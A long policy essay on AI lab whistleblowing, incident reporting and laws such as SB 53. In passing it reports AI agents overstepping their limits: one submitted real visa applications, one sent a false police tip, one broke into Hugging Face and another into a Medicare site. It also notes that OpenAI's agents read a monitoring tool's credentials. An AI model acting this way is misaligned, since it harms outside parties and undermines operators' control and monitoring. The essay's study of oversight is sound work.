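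Selection could also hide some of the risk. People who correctly expect their manager to punish them may stay silent, so those who do report can face less risk than their silent colleagues would. And a report that leads to a poor review and a quiet resignation may never appear on any list. The true figure for AI labs could therefore be well below 57% and still be high enough to cause reasonable concern.

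AIWI's collection has the same weakness. AIWI reviewed more than 70 cases and published 22, only six of them about people who gave their names. In all six, the company changed something afterwards, and one of the six people still works for the company involved. Another, Lukasz Krupski, reported safety problems at Tesla, won two legal cases and about £10,000, and is still unemployed. Six cases can't show how common these outcomes are, but they do show somebody who is considering going public what can happen.

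Beri and Baker's figures are more informative about what whistleblowers had to overcome. Whistleblowers feared retaliation in at least 43% of the cases, doubted that anyone would act in at least 40%, and faced social pressure in at least 47%. Because all of these people reported anyway, the obstacles may be more common, or stronger, among people who kept quiet.

The well-known cases can affect reporting even though they are unrepresentative. An employee who has heard of Gebru, Aschenbrenner and the three researchers, but not of anyone whose report went smoothly, has a biased sample. A company could correct this bias by publishing how many safety reports it received, how many led to changes, and how many of the people who reported still worked there a year later.

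### How to detect a chilling effect

Comparing the number of safety reports at OpenAI before and after 1 October would not show whether the dismissals frightened people. According to the House Democrats' letter, OpenAI has paused training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. With fewer tests, there are fewer incidents to report. The break-in may also have made staff more alert to problems, which would increase the number of reports.

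The share of logged incidents that staff report would be a better measure than the number of reports. Suppose a lab's logs show 40 risky incidents in the three months before a dismissal, and staff reported 30 of them (75%). In the next three months, the logs show 20 incidents, and staff reported 14 (70%). The number of reports fell by more than half, but the share barely changed, so there is little sign that staff became afraid to report. If they had reported only eight of the 20 (40%), chance would not easily explain the drop.

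Researchers would then need to rule out other causes of the fall in reporting. They could compare teams that knew the dismissed people, or that regularly deal with outside assessors, with the company's other teams. If fear is the cause, reporting should fall most in the teams with those connections. Comparing OpenAI with other labs would also help. But employees of those labs read the same news and may have become more cautious too, which would make the effect at OpenAI look smaller than it was.

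The kind of report matters as well. Frightened staff might stop reporting minor concerns first and still report serious ones, as Dahl and Knepper argued about harassment charges. They might also switch from signed to anonymous reports, or raise problems in conversation instead of by email. A fall in messages to outsiders needs careful interpretation, because staff could be hiding safety problems from assessors or could have stopped sharing trade secrets, as OpenAI says it wants. Assessors could tell the two apart by recording how often employees decline to answer questions the company has authorised them to answer.

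A survey would help explain why people report or withhold concerns, provided that someone had asked the same questions before the dismissals. Without earlier answers, researchers could not tell whether any fear was new. They could still ask people whether they had held back a particular concern since October and what they thought would happen if they raised it, but people's memories of how freely they spoke in the summer may have changed since then.

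## Whether the hospital and aviation findings apply to AI labs

Much of the argument that frightened staff leave dangerous problems unreported rests on evidence from other workplaces, because nobody has measured under-reporting inside an AI lab. Premise 4 is that evidence from medicine and aviation is a sound guide to AI labs. This may be true of only some findings, because each one held under particular conditions. A surgeon's phrases changed what students did because the surgeon outranked them. AI evaluators also have managers, so that finding may apply to them. The aviation evidence may be less relevant, because pilots report to NASA partly to protect their licences and evaluators have none.

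### Agreement on what counts as an error

A nurse can recognise a wrong dose by checking the prescription, and a pilot can recognise a wrong altitude by checking the clearance. Reporting can be nearly complete when an event is this easy to recognise and nobody is to blame. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025), a study of nine safety-critical industries in the United States, cites an estimate that the FAA has records of 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft.

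AI companies have no settled standard for what counts as an incident. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) found that some definitions include events that could have caused harm, while others, such as the EU's, mostly cover harm that happened. California requires companies to report "critical safety incidents", but state officials said the Hugging Face break-in fell below the threshold, according to GovAI's September 2026 policy brief *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*.

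*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (NIST, NSA and CISA, October 2026) defines a control incident as one in which an AI agent takes significant, uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator set. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, applies this definition to a case Anthropic disclosed. The company had told a model to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications. The State Department processed none of them, but a control incident need not affect anyone outside the company. The agencies define a near miss as an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident.

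If the agent in the invented case started trying passwords on another company's server, the evaluator could now point to a published definition. That definition does not cover the old checkpoint, because it is about what agents do and not how people test them. The anaesthesiologists in Boston most often held back because they were unsure about the problem. An evaluation shortcut is usually harder to be sure about than a wrong dose, so staff at AI labs may hesitate over shortcuts even more than nurses do over drug errors.

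Unclear rules also help people who would prefer not to report. Wei and Heim describe US state laws that did not require companies to disclose thefts of encrypted data. Companies then kept quiet about thefts in which the intruder had also taken the key.

### What the person reporting has at stake

Pilots share the danger with their passengers, while an AI evaluator's own safety rarely depends on a launch document. Gabriel Accascina, who once reported an airspace error to NASA, argues in CircleID's *Safe for Whom?* that people volunteer problems when they believe this will make things safer, including for themselves. The fact that crews spoke up in nearly all of the recorded aircraft accidents is therefore a poor guide to what evaluators will do. Nurses are a better guide, although they can see their patients and an evaluator may never meet anyone the model hurts.

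Pilots and nurses also often report their own mistakes, so a promise of immunity is valuable to them. Immunity would do little for an evaluator reporting somebody else's shortcut, but it could help an engineer who had accidentally left a test environment connected to the internet. Suppose a colleague has a 60% chance of finding the open connection in the logs, and the engineer would then lose $50,000 in bonuses. Hiding the mistake loses the engineer $30,000 on average, while reporting it with immunity brings only some embarrassment. If nobody would ever find the connection, the engineer loses nothing by hiding it, and immunity gives them no reason to come forward.

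Justin Flores, a reader who replied to Accascina, made a similar point about regulators. Air traffic controllers can see without a report that an aircraft is in the wrong place, but the public learned of the recent AI break-ins only when companies chose to disclose them. Flores also doubted that lawmakers would offer AI companies the limited immunity that pilots get.

AI evaluators do not need a licence to work, so no regulator can promise to protect their licences if they report a problem. They also lack the unions that help run the FAA's airline programmes. According to Wei and Heim, unions are "virtually non-existent" in the AI industry. Without a union representative, an evaluator who reported a problem would probably face her manager and the company's lawyers alone. Both differences should make AI staff more reluctant to report. The airline programmes do not strictly require a union,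 so a lab could partly make up for the lack of one by letting staff elect a representative to review reports.

### Who would receive the reports

NASA's system depends on reports going to a body that neither employs nor regulates pilots, and several organisations have proposed something similar for AI. *Establishing an AI Incident Reporting Database* (2025), a memo from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, describes a voluntary hub where people could give their names to the hub's staff and nobody else. The Federation of American Scientists has proposed a federal hub that also draws on NASA's system. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommends a system for reporting harmful events and cites NASA's as an example of a confidential one. *Beyond Training* (2026) endorses Chatzipanagiotis's argument that the EU should separate AI incident reports from legal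 liability and set up independent investigators. It also warns that companies tend to suppress reports, or regulators to politicise them, unless companies, regulators and investigators are separate bodies, as in aviation.

Technology companies have proposed a system with less government involvement. In August 2026 the Open Secure AI Alliance drafted a plan for a Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* describes it as a way to learn confidentially from security incidents and near misses. Members would report cases such as an AI system entering another organisation's computers without permission, according to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026). Government agencies could take part only as "non-controlling observers". Accascina objects that SAFE has no equivalent of NASA, a public body with no commercial interest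 in the outcome.

SAFE takes reports from organisations, and the October guidance asks organisations to notify the government voluntarily. Neither would help an evaluator whose manager ignores her, because a company can pass on only what it knows and is willing to share. GovAI recommends trying out safe harbours, which limit the legal consequences for those who report early and candidly. Hoefer points out that a frank report could show a plaintiff or prosecutor what the company knew and when, so companies have reason to want this protection. But a safe harbour for the company would not stop it from punishing the employee who first raised the problem.

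### Trade secrets and small teams

A pilot's report about a misunderstood clearance contains nothing of commercial value to a rival airline, but a report about an AI incident may reveal what an unreleased model can do or how the company trained it. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) warns that fear of exposing intellectual property can lead to under-reporting. That fear should not stop the evaluator from telling her manager, who already knows this information, but it may deter her from telling an outsider, because the company could treat her report as a leak.

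Removing an evaluator's name from a report may not hide her identity. Suppose she works in a team of 12 and reports anonymously that the safety results come from a three-week-old checkpoint, which only three people could have known. That detail raises a manager's chance of identifying her by guessing at random from one in 12 to one in three. His chances may be better if one of the three was on holiday, or if she had complained about testing before. The company's computers may also record who opened the files.

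An airline pilot's report is much harder to trace. Suppose 3,000 crews could have misunderstood a clearance at a busy airport in a given year. Even if a remark about the weather ruled out 99% of them, 30 crews would remain.

The table uses invented figures to illustrate the difference. The assumptions are that a manager who blames somebody for a report has a 6% chance of getting that person dismissed, that dismissal costs $2 million, and that a manager who does not know who wrote the report blames one of the possible authors at random.

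| Possible authors | Chance that the manager blames the right one | Expected cost to the author |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (a signed report) | Certain | $120,000 |
| 3 members of the team | 1 in 3 | $40,000 |
| All 12 members of the team | 1 in 12 | $10,000 |
| 3,000 airline crews | 1 in 3,000 | $40 |

The evaluator's two colleagues who knew about the checkpoint would each face the same $40,000 risk from her report, so they might press her not to send it.

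A researcher could leave out the detail that identifies her. *Beyond Predictable Paths* recommends that standard reports avoid free text and use categories broad enough for each to contain many reports. But if she wrote only "problem with evaluation records", nobody would know which document to correct. NASA's staff can ask a pilot for missing details before they remove the name. Wei and Heim note that anonymous reports can make such follow-up impossible, and that people fear reprisals even when a system is anonymous. Even if a national database removed company names, readers could often guess which company a report was about, because so few train the most advanced models.

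### Incidents that surface without a human report

A nurse's memory may be the only record of her drug error, but an AI agent's actions usually leave logs that software can search. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) describes a lab where alerts from automated monitoring go to dedicated safety and security teams. No employee has to accuse anyone to trigger these alerts, so an agent's actions should be less likely than a nurse's mistakes to stay hidden because someone was afraid to report them.

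Automated monitors still miss many problems. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. Those services were already in use, so the share could differ for models in testing. Detection can also be slow. Hoefer describes a model that sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July 2026 while Anthropic was testing it. The company did not detect this until late September.

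People also have to act on what a monitor finds. *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Sabin, 2026) reports that a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity on 27 June, but on-call staff decided that the evaluation could continue. A month earlier, an internal team had seen agents reach the internet without permission. OpenAI's agents later read credentials belonging to the monitoring tool, so a company may have to protect its monitors from the models they watch.

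Monitors are least useful when the problem is what people did. If a colleague tests an old checkpoint, the log shows a test that ran normally. Somebody has to compare the log with the launch document to notice that readers will take "the model" to mean the version on sale. Software could compare version numbers, but it would be harder to use software to detect that a team ran a test five times and published only the best result, or shortened a test because a manager asked them to in a meeting. A monitor also can't raise an alert about a test that nobody connected it to.

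Suppose that staff at a lab report half of its 70 risky incidents and half of its 30 evaluation shortcuts in a year. The lab misses 35 incidents and 15 shortcuts. It then installs a monitor that catches 80% of the incidents but none of the shortcuts, and staff report half of the 14 incidents that remain. The lab now misses seven incidents and 15 shortcuts, so shortcuts rise from 30% of the problems it misses to 68%. Fear among staff would do less damage overall, and most of the remaining damage would be to the reliability of the lab's tests. The monitor could also make staff less likely to report incidents, if they assume that it has already caught them.

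### How fast releases shorten the useful life of a report

A pilot's safety report to NASA can stay useful for years, because other crews will fly the same approach. Pilots must file within ten days to be protected from penalties. If an AI evaluator finds a problem two days before a model's public release and takes nine days to report it, her report would meet the pilots' deadline but arrive a week after the release. Her company could still correct its documentation, rerun the tests or restrict the model. But if it had published the model's weights, the numbers needed to run a copy, it could not recall the copies people had downloaded.

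Suppose a nervous employee needs five days to check her facts, sound out a friend and decide whether to report a problem. Five days is less than 3% of a six-month testing period but half of a ten-day one. If she noticed the problem two days before launch, she would report it too late. The same amount of fear therefore does more harm at a company that releases models quickly, where a late report may be little better than none. The deadline can also make reporting more frightening, since colleagues will know whose message delayed the launch.

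Different parts of the older evidence therefore apply at different times. In the last days before a launch, the evaluator is more like a student watching a surgeon make a mistake than a pilot filling in a form after landing. Confidential forms are better suited to problems that recur. If the company's standard launch document has no space for a version number, a report that leads the company to add one will improve every later launch, and a company that releases a model each month will benefit sooner than one that does so each year.

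### Whether one company's lesson helps another

*Crash Course for Robotaxis* (Bauranov, 2026) credits aviation's institutions with turning one operator's failure into mandatory changes for all the others. This works partly because airlines fly similar aircraft to the same airports. For example, the crew that narrowly missed the mountain near Dulles could have warned TWA's pilots about the exact mistake those pilots later made.

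AI labs seem to share this condition despite their secrecy. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) reports that after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, other developers quickly identified similar incidents of their own that they had missed or not disclosed. *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel, 2025) reports that outside researchers who find a flaw often tell only one developer, although the flaw affects several. It proposes a coordination centre that would pass each report to every affected company.

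It is difficult to share the lessons of an AI accident in time to prevent a similar one elsewhere. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that OpenAI waited a month to tell the Australian government that one of its agents had breached a Medicare statistics website, and that Google took nearly two months to tell the public that its Gemini model had hacked three companies. In the meantime, a rival could have run the same kind of test and had the same accident. Leading developers have agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities, but the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) calls the details of the agreement's use unclear. In November 2026, NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) still listed sharing incident information as an area for future work.

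### The case for transfer and the case against

The best reason to expect the older findings to hold in AI labs is that the same obstacles to speaking up appear in workplaces with little else in common. Consultants, medical students, flight attendants, Boeing's inspectors and NHS nurses differ in their pay, training and legal protection. In each group, some people kept quiet or softened their objections because somebody had power over them, or because they thought nothing would change. AI researchers also have managers and need their colleagues' goodwill, and those who have spoken about reporting describe similar worries, so the same obstacles probably affect them too.

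This argument is a reason to expect the same obstacles in AI labs, but it doesn't show how common they are. Fear of punishment at the European airline was far more common than fear for one's career in the hospital studies, so neither field provides a reliable estimate for AI labs.

Wei and Heim give the strongest reasons to doubt that aviation's voluntary reporting systems suit AI. AI companies compete in ways that discourage sharing, their staff lack unions, and their products can do harm in many industries at once. The FAA also works closely with airlines, and a similar relationship in AI could give companies too much influence over their regulator. Wei and Heim's most telling example is the US railways, whose regulator created a confidential system for reporting near misses and had NASA run it, as in aviation. Only 23 of 800 railway companies took part, and some later withdrew because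 they thought it was ineffective. Railways have more in common with airlines than AI labs do, so having a neutral body receive reports is unlikely to be enough on its own.

The railway figure is a share of companies, regardless of their size, so the system may have covered a larger share of workers. Governments can also require reports, as Denmark did, instead of waiting for companies to volunteer. *Beyond Predictable Paths* cites the EU's aviation regulation as evidence that reporting can be required without punishing the people who report. Most importantly, Wei and Heim discuss systems that collect reports from many companies and people, and they leave whistleblowing out of their study. Their objections have little bearing on whether an evaluator will tell her own manager about an old checkpoint. Premise 4 is therefore stronger for the hospital findings on speaking up to a superior than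 for the aviation findings on reporting to an outside body.

The ratings below are judgements about whether each finding would hold in AI labs, and do not measure how good the original evidence was.

| Finding from older fields | Transfer to AI labs | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Junior staff object more when a senior person invites objections | Likely | It depends on rank, which labs also have |
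| Futility and fear of colleagues' reactions keep people quiet, as well as fear of dismissal | Likely | AI staff describe the same obstacles |
| A rise in reports can mean more errors or more openness | Likely | A count of reports depends on both in any workplace |
| People complain less when dismissal would cost them more | Likely | Many AI staff would lose valuable shares |
| One organisation's near miss can warn others | Likely | Other labs found similar incidents after OpenAI's disclosure |
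| A general sense of job insecurity reduces reporting | Uncertain | The older evidence is weak and mostly concerns workers' own injuries |
| Immunity for honest errors increases reporting | Uncertain | Evaluation shortcuts are often deliberate and somebody else's |
| A neutral receiver attracts many reports | Uncertain | NASA's railway system attracted few companies |
| Removing names protects the person who reported | Unlikely | In a small team, the details can identify the author |
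| Crew members nearly always speak up before an accident | Unlikely | Evaluators are rarely in danger themselves |
| Half or more of all incidents go unreported, as in US hospitals | Unlikely as a figure for labs | Logs and monitors reveal some incidents without a human report |

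## Laws and company rules that protect people who report

A law or company rule can change the evaluator's decision mainly by lowering the chance that she loses her job because of a report (Δp), reducing what she loses if that happens (L), or making it more likely that somebody acts on what she says (q). It can do much less to keep her colleagues from being annoyed with her.

### What SB 53 covers

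The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) took effect in January 2026. It applies to companies that have trained a model using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, with extra duties for those whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million. Outsiders often cannot tell which companies qualify. According to *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, by the legal research organisation LawAI, OpenAI was the only company publicly known to meet both thresholds in late January 2026.

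SB 53's own protections apply to a "covered employee", meaning someone "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". Such incidents include loss of control over a model, when it results in injury or death. An evaluator who tests models for weapons knowledge and hacking ability very probably qualifies, but an engineer who maintains the training software may not, even though he could be first to notice that somebody has switched off a monitor. LawAI expects the term to include most staff whose work relates to safety, but thinks a court may have to decide.

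California's AI law does not extend its whistleblower protections to contractors, although AI companies often hire them for red-teaming. An analysis by the California State Assembly lists the removal of contractors among the amendments to the bill. Winshell (2025) also reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed who was eligible.

A covered employee can report that the company has broken SB 53, or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The model must also contribute by giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, by carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by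 escaping control.

The employee needs only reasonable cause to believe the danger exists. But LawAI worries that the threshold will still deter people, because nobody can calculate the harm from a new kind of risk that precisely. An evaluator may be able to tell that a model gives better weapons advice than it did last month, but not whether the advice could kill 40 people or 60. New York's general whistleblower law, by contrast, covers a significant danger to even one person.

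The report may go to the state Attorney General, a federal authority, someone with authority over the employee, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem. The company may not punish the employee for reporting or use a contract to prevent the report.

### Other staff and section 1102.5

Employees who fall outside SB 53's definition can rely on an older law. The California Legislature's *CA Labor Code § 1102.5* (2024) protects employees in every industry who report suspected breaches of the law to a government agency, to a manager or to a colleague with authority to investigate. It does not cover reports of dangers that are legal, so until recently it was of little use to an employee worried about an AI model.

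SB 53 made section 1102.5 more useful by placing new duties on large developers. A large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. When it releases a new or substantially modified model, it must also publish a summary of its tests for catastrophic risk. It must not make materially misleading statements about those risks. Section 1102.5 now protects any employee who reports a breach of these duties.

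The California Supreme Court has read that section broadly. In *People ex rel. Garcia-Brower v. Kolla's, Inc.* (Liu, 2023), it held that a report can count even if the person receiving it already knows about the violation. An evaluator would not lose protection just because she suspects that her manager knows about the old checkpoint.

### The old checkpoint under California law

Suppose the evaluator tells her manager that the weapons results come from a three-week-old checkpoint. She doesn't know whether the version about to ship is dangerous, so she would struggle to show reasonable cause to believe in a catastrophic danger. She would do better to argue that the launch document breaks SB 53 by being misleading about catastrophic risk. The law exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, so the company could reply that its staff honestly and reasonably thought the later training was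 trivial. But she might still be protected even if this defence succeeded, because she needs only reasonable cause to suspect a breach.

SB 53 protects a covered employee who believes that the company "has violated" the law, but two days before launch the company has not yet published the document. Read literally, the law could protect her less now, when the mistake is easiest to correct, than after the public has seen the table. Her position would be stronger if the company's published framework promised tests on the final version, because the company might then already be in breach. A court might also read SB 53 in her favor, since the law requires courts to interpret it liberally.

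If she only thinks that leaving out the version number is sloppy, and says so, neither law clearly protects her. Many useful safety reports are probably like this, because the person who notices a problem does not yet know how serious it is.

She could instead call the Attorney General's hotline, but the same limits on subject matter would apply. The Attorney General can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for a misleading statement, so the office can act on her report. LawAI notes that the Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene when a danger breaks no law. Either way, the office is unlikely to correct a launch document within two days.

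### The anonymous channel and the courts

Large developers must give covered employees a way to report anonymously inside the company. This can lower Δp by making it harder to identify who wrote a report, though less so in a small team. The company must update the person every month on its investigation and response. Every quarter, it must also share reports with its officers and directors, except any whom a report accuses. These duties should raise q, since a manager can't quietly ignore a report that the board will see. But the first update could arrive four weeks after the launch.

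LawAI found that SB 53 sets a lower standard for using the anonymous reporting channel than for protection from retaliation. An employee may use the channel if she believes in good faith that there is a problem, but the ban on retaliation covers her only if she has reasonable cause to believe it. An evaluator acting on a hunch could therefore use the channel properly and still have no protection under SB 53 if her manager worked out who she was.

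If a company dismisses an employee who reported a safety problem and she sues, she must first show that her report probably contributed to the decision. The company then has to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed her anyway for legitimate reasons. Before the case ends, the court can order temporary relief, which might include returning her to her job. When deciding whether to order it, the court must consider whether her colleagues would be discouraged from reporting. If she wins, the court can order the company to pay her legal fees.

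A right to sue mainly reduces L, the researcher's expected loss if she is dismissed. Suppose dismissal would cost her $2 million, and she thinks she has a 40% chance of winning $1.5 million in court. The right to sue then lowers L from $2 million to $1.4 million. If reporting raises her chance of dismissal by five percentage points, the expected cost of reporting falls from $100,000 to $70,000. That helps, but it may not persuade someone who dreads years of litigation to report.

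The prospect of a lawsuit should also make the company more reluctant to dismiss her, which lowers Δp. The state's own penalty adds little to this deterrent. According to LawAI, it is no more than $10,000 per violation, or 0.002% of annual revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue. In other industries, laws with small penalties for retaliation did little to make work safer.

### Telling an outside evaluator or a journalist

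If the evaluator sends her finding to an outside safety group or a newspaper, California's whistleblower laws generally do not protect her. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, quoted by Nolan, says that disclosures to private groups "probably shouldn't be" protected. Bullock and Arnold (2025) explain in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, an article on the federal bill, that if a law is too broad, disgruntled employees could pass technical secrets to competitors and go unpunished. Legislators can also require a government office to keep secrets, whereas anyone can set up a safety group.

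The case for wider protection starts from how little the government requires companies to reveal. Two days before OpenAI dismissed the three researchers, its president signed a White House accord whose commitments include working with an independent auditor or evaluator. President Trump called the accord "morally binding". In *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, written with Alex Turner and Amber Scorah, AIWI founder Koch (2026) objects that under a voluntary system companies share what they want and hide the rest. To make up for this, outside evaluators need to hear from staff as well as from the people the company chooses to send. Constantin reports that the House Democrats who wrote to OpenAI in October also asked it to promise not to dismiss whistleblowers who share safety information.

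A law could protect disclosures to evaluators who have been given access by the company and have signed confidentiality agreements. This would address most of Bullock and Arnold's concern, because a competitor could not pose as such an evaluator. It would not help an evaluator who wants to warn the public.

### European rules and the federal bill

The European Union's Whistleblowing Directive, passed in 2019, protects people who report breaches of EU law, and since August 2026 it has covered breaches of the AI Act. In November 2025, the EU opened a secure tool for reporting concerns about AI, according to Transformer. The AI Act requires developers to evaluate the most powerful general-purpose models, so testing the wrong version could be a breach. But the directive would normally protect the evaluator only if she worked under the law of an EU country, for example at her company's Dublin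 office.

The directive protects contractors and relatives as well as employees. SB 53 does not protect relatives, and LawAI thinks this could strongly discourage reports in the San Francisco Bay Area, where both members of a couple often work in AI. If the evaluator's husband could also lose his job because of her report, L includes his pay and shares as well as hers.

Congress has considered a broader law than California's. Senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues from both parties introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (U.S. Senate, 2025) in May of that year. The bill was still in committee in June 2026, according to Legisletter's tracking page, *S. 1792*. That month, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First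 Try*). These protections do not appear to have become law by early December.

The bill would protect reports of a "substantial and specific" danger to public safety, public health or national security, even if the company had broken no law and the danger threatened far fewer than 50 deaths. However, the protection depends on wording about whether the company responded appropriately to the danger (AIWI, 2026). The evaluator might find this hard to judge before her manager has had a chance to respond.

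Bullock and Arnold point out that the bill would also stop companies from using contracts to take these rights away. Many departing OpenAI staff feared their contracts had done this. Someone who proved retaliation could get her job back and receive double the pay she had missed. This would reduce L, but by less if courts did not count forfeited shares as pay.

| | SB 53 | Section 1102.5 | EU directive | Federal bill (not law) |
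|---|---|---|---|---|
| People protected | Employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents | All employees | Employees, contractors and relatives | Current and former employees, and contractors |
| Dangers that break no law | Catastrophic risks only | No | No | Substantial and specific dangers |
| Telling an outside evaluator | No | No | Only if the company has appointed the evaluator to receive reports | No |
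| Telling a journalist | No | No | In limited circumstances | No |

Other proposals in Congress could help or harm AI staff. In October 2026, three House members introduced a bill to protect whistleblowers at companies under the Federal Trade Commission's jurisdiction, according to Congresswoman Jan Schakowsky's *Schakowsky, Trahan, Kean Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Protect FTC Whistleblowers* (2026). The commission acts against deceptive business claims, which might include a misleading launch document.

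The draft Great American AI Act contains whistleblower protections but would also override many state AI laws. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, judges that this override would make the draft, as written, do more harm than good. If a federal law cancelled SB 53's safety duties, section 1102.5 might survive, but AI staff would have fewer breaches to report under it.

### What company policies promise

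Company policies can protect reports that the law does not. OpenAI (2026) announced a revised Raising Concerns Policy in January and said that it bans retaliation against employees who raise issues about AI safety, the law or company rules. This promise would probably cover the evaluator's remark about a missing version number, even if she suspected no breach of the law. However, OpenAI is the first to decide whether it has kept the promise.

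The same company teams may also have conflicting duties. OpenAI's compliance, legal, employee relations and security teams handle reports of possible violations. According to Transformer, the legal team has a conflict of interest because it would also defend the company if the employee sued. OpenAI's security staff questioned the three researchers about a suspected leak, so an employee may hesitate to send a complaint that those staff might read. The board's audit committee may see some reports, but the announcement does not guarantee that it will see all of them.

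In December 2025 Transformer reported that Anthropic was about to become the second major AI company to publish a whistleblowing policy. Google's parent, Alphabet, and Meta did not answer Transformer's questions about whether they would publish theirs. After AIWI campaigned for companies to publish details of their reporting systems, one AI company, which Koch would not name, sent it a letter demanding that it stop.

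A published policy lets staff find out whom to tell, and lets outsiders compare companies, as the Future of Life Institute does. But a company could score well for a policy that its staff have never read or do not trust. Koch has asked companies to publish how often staff use their reporting channels and what happens to each report. OpenAI had not committed to doing so by December 2025.

SB 53 will produce some evidence on use, because from January 2027 the Attorney General must publish anonymised information each year about the reports received from covered employees. These figures will leave out anything staff tell only their managers, and they will be as ambiguous as other counts of reports. But companies must tell covered employees about their rights, so a small number is less likely to mean that few people know about the hotline.

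### Assessors inside the labs

In late 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let outside assessors work inside their companies. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) says that six METR staff will have access similar to an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

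Staff at both companies now work near outsiders who are allowed to see confidential material, but that does not mean staff are allowed to bring them complaints. Answering an assessor who asks which checkpoint produced the safety table is plainly part of the evaluator's job, but if she brings it up unprompted, a manager could say that launch documents were outside the assessor's scope. This is a realistic worry at OpenAI, where Korbak says he lost his job over how he communicated with METR.

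A report to an assessor from METR may not qualify for protection under SB 53, because the assessor is neither a public authority nor the evaluator's manager, and having access like an employee's does not make the assessor a "covered employee". The evaluator could protect herself somewhat by telling her manager the same thing at the same time, since that report could qualify. LawAI notes that SB 53 also gives organisations that evaluate models no protection from retaliation, so a company could respond to an unwelcome finding by ending the contract.

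Assessors may still improve q more than a hotline does, because they understand the tests and can publish what they find. They could also compare launch documents with test files without waiting for a tip, so no employee would have to take a risk. To authorise staff to report to assessors, a company would need to add promises to the agreement that staff may raise any safety concern with an assessor and that managers will not ask who did.

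### Leaks and poor performers

Employers object that broad protection would excuse leaks. OpenAI distinguishes raising concerns from revealing trade secrets. It forbids revealing them unless the law protects the disclosure, and says this is partly because its technology matters to US national security. The objection is fairly weak for reports to the government, because SB 53 exempts employees' reports from California's public records law, and officials must strongly consider trade secrets before passing the reports to other agencies. The objection is much stronger for reports to the press, because a journalist may receive a whole file on a model's training when only one line concerns safety, and publication can't be undone.

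A related worry is that an employee who expects to lose her job will make a report to become harder to dismiss. SB 53 limits this by requiring reasonable cause for a report, and by letting companies dismiss people for unrelated conduct even while a court order is in force. If an evaluator had two poor reviews in the year before her report, her employer has a good chance of proving that it would have dismissed her anyway. The employer has much less evidence if her first poor review came a month after the report.

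The objection still has some force, because "clear and convincing" is a demanding standard. A company that keeps poor records may decide that keeping a bad employee is cheaper than fighting her in court. But a self-interested report can also be correct. If the old checkpoint did hide a dangerous change, the public benefits from the report whatever the evaluator's motive.

### Narrower remedies

Some remedies would reduce the fear of reporting without permitting leaks. For example, giving a dismissed employee written reasons could reassure colleagues and would help the employee decide whether to sue.

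Independent review before dismissal would go further. A rule could require a company to get approval from a reviewer, chosen jointly by staff and management, before dismissing anyone who has made a safety report in the past year. A person suspected of stealing secrets should not keep her access during the review, so the company could suspend it immediately but keep paying her until the reviewer decides.

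For highly paid researchers, continued vesting may matter more than pay. Suppose the evaluator has $2 million of shares that will vest evenly over the next two years, and a dispute about her dismissal takes one year. If her shares kept vesting during the dispute, she would receive $1 million of them even if she lost. If reporting raises her chance of dismissal by five percentage points, continued vesting would cut the expected cost of reporting from $100,000 to $50,000.

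A rule that generous would reward baseless complaints. The company could instead continue vesting for one month while the reviewer makes a preliminary check of the complaint's merits. A baseless complaint would then cost the company about $83,000 in shares, and a plausible one would keep the evaluator's shares vesting until the dispute ended.
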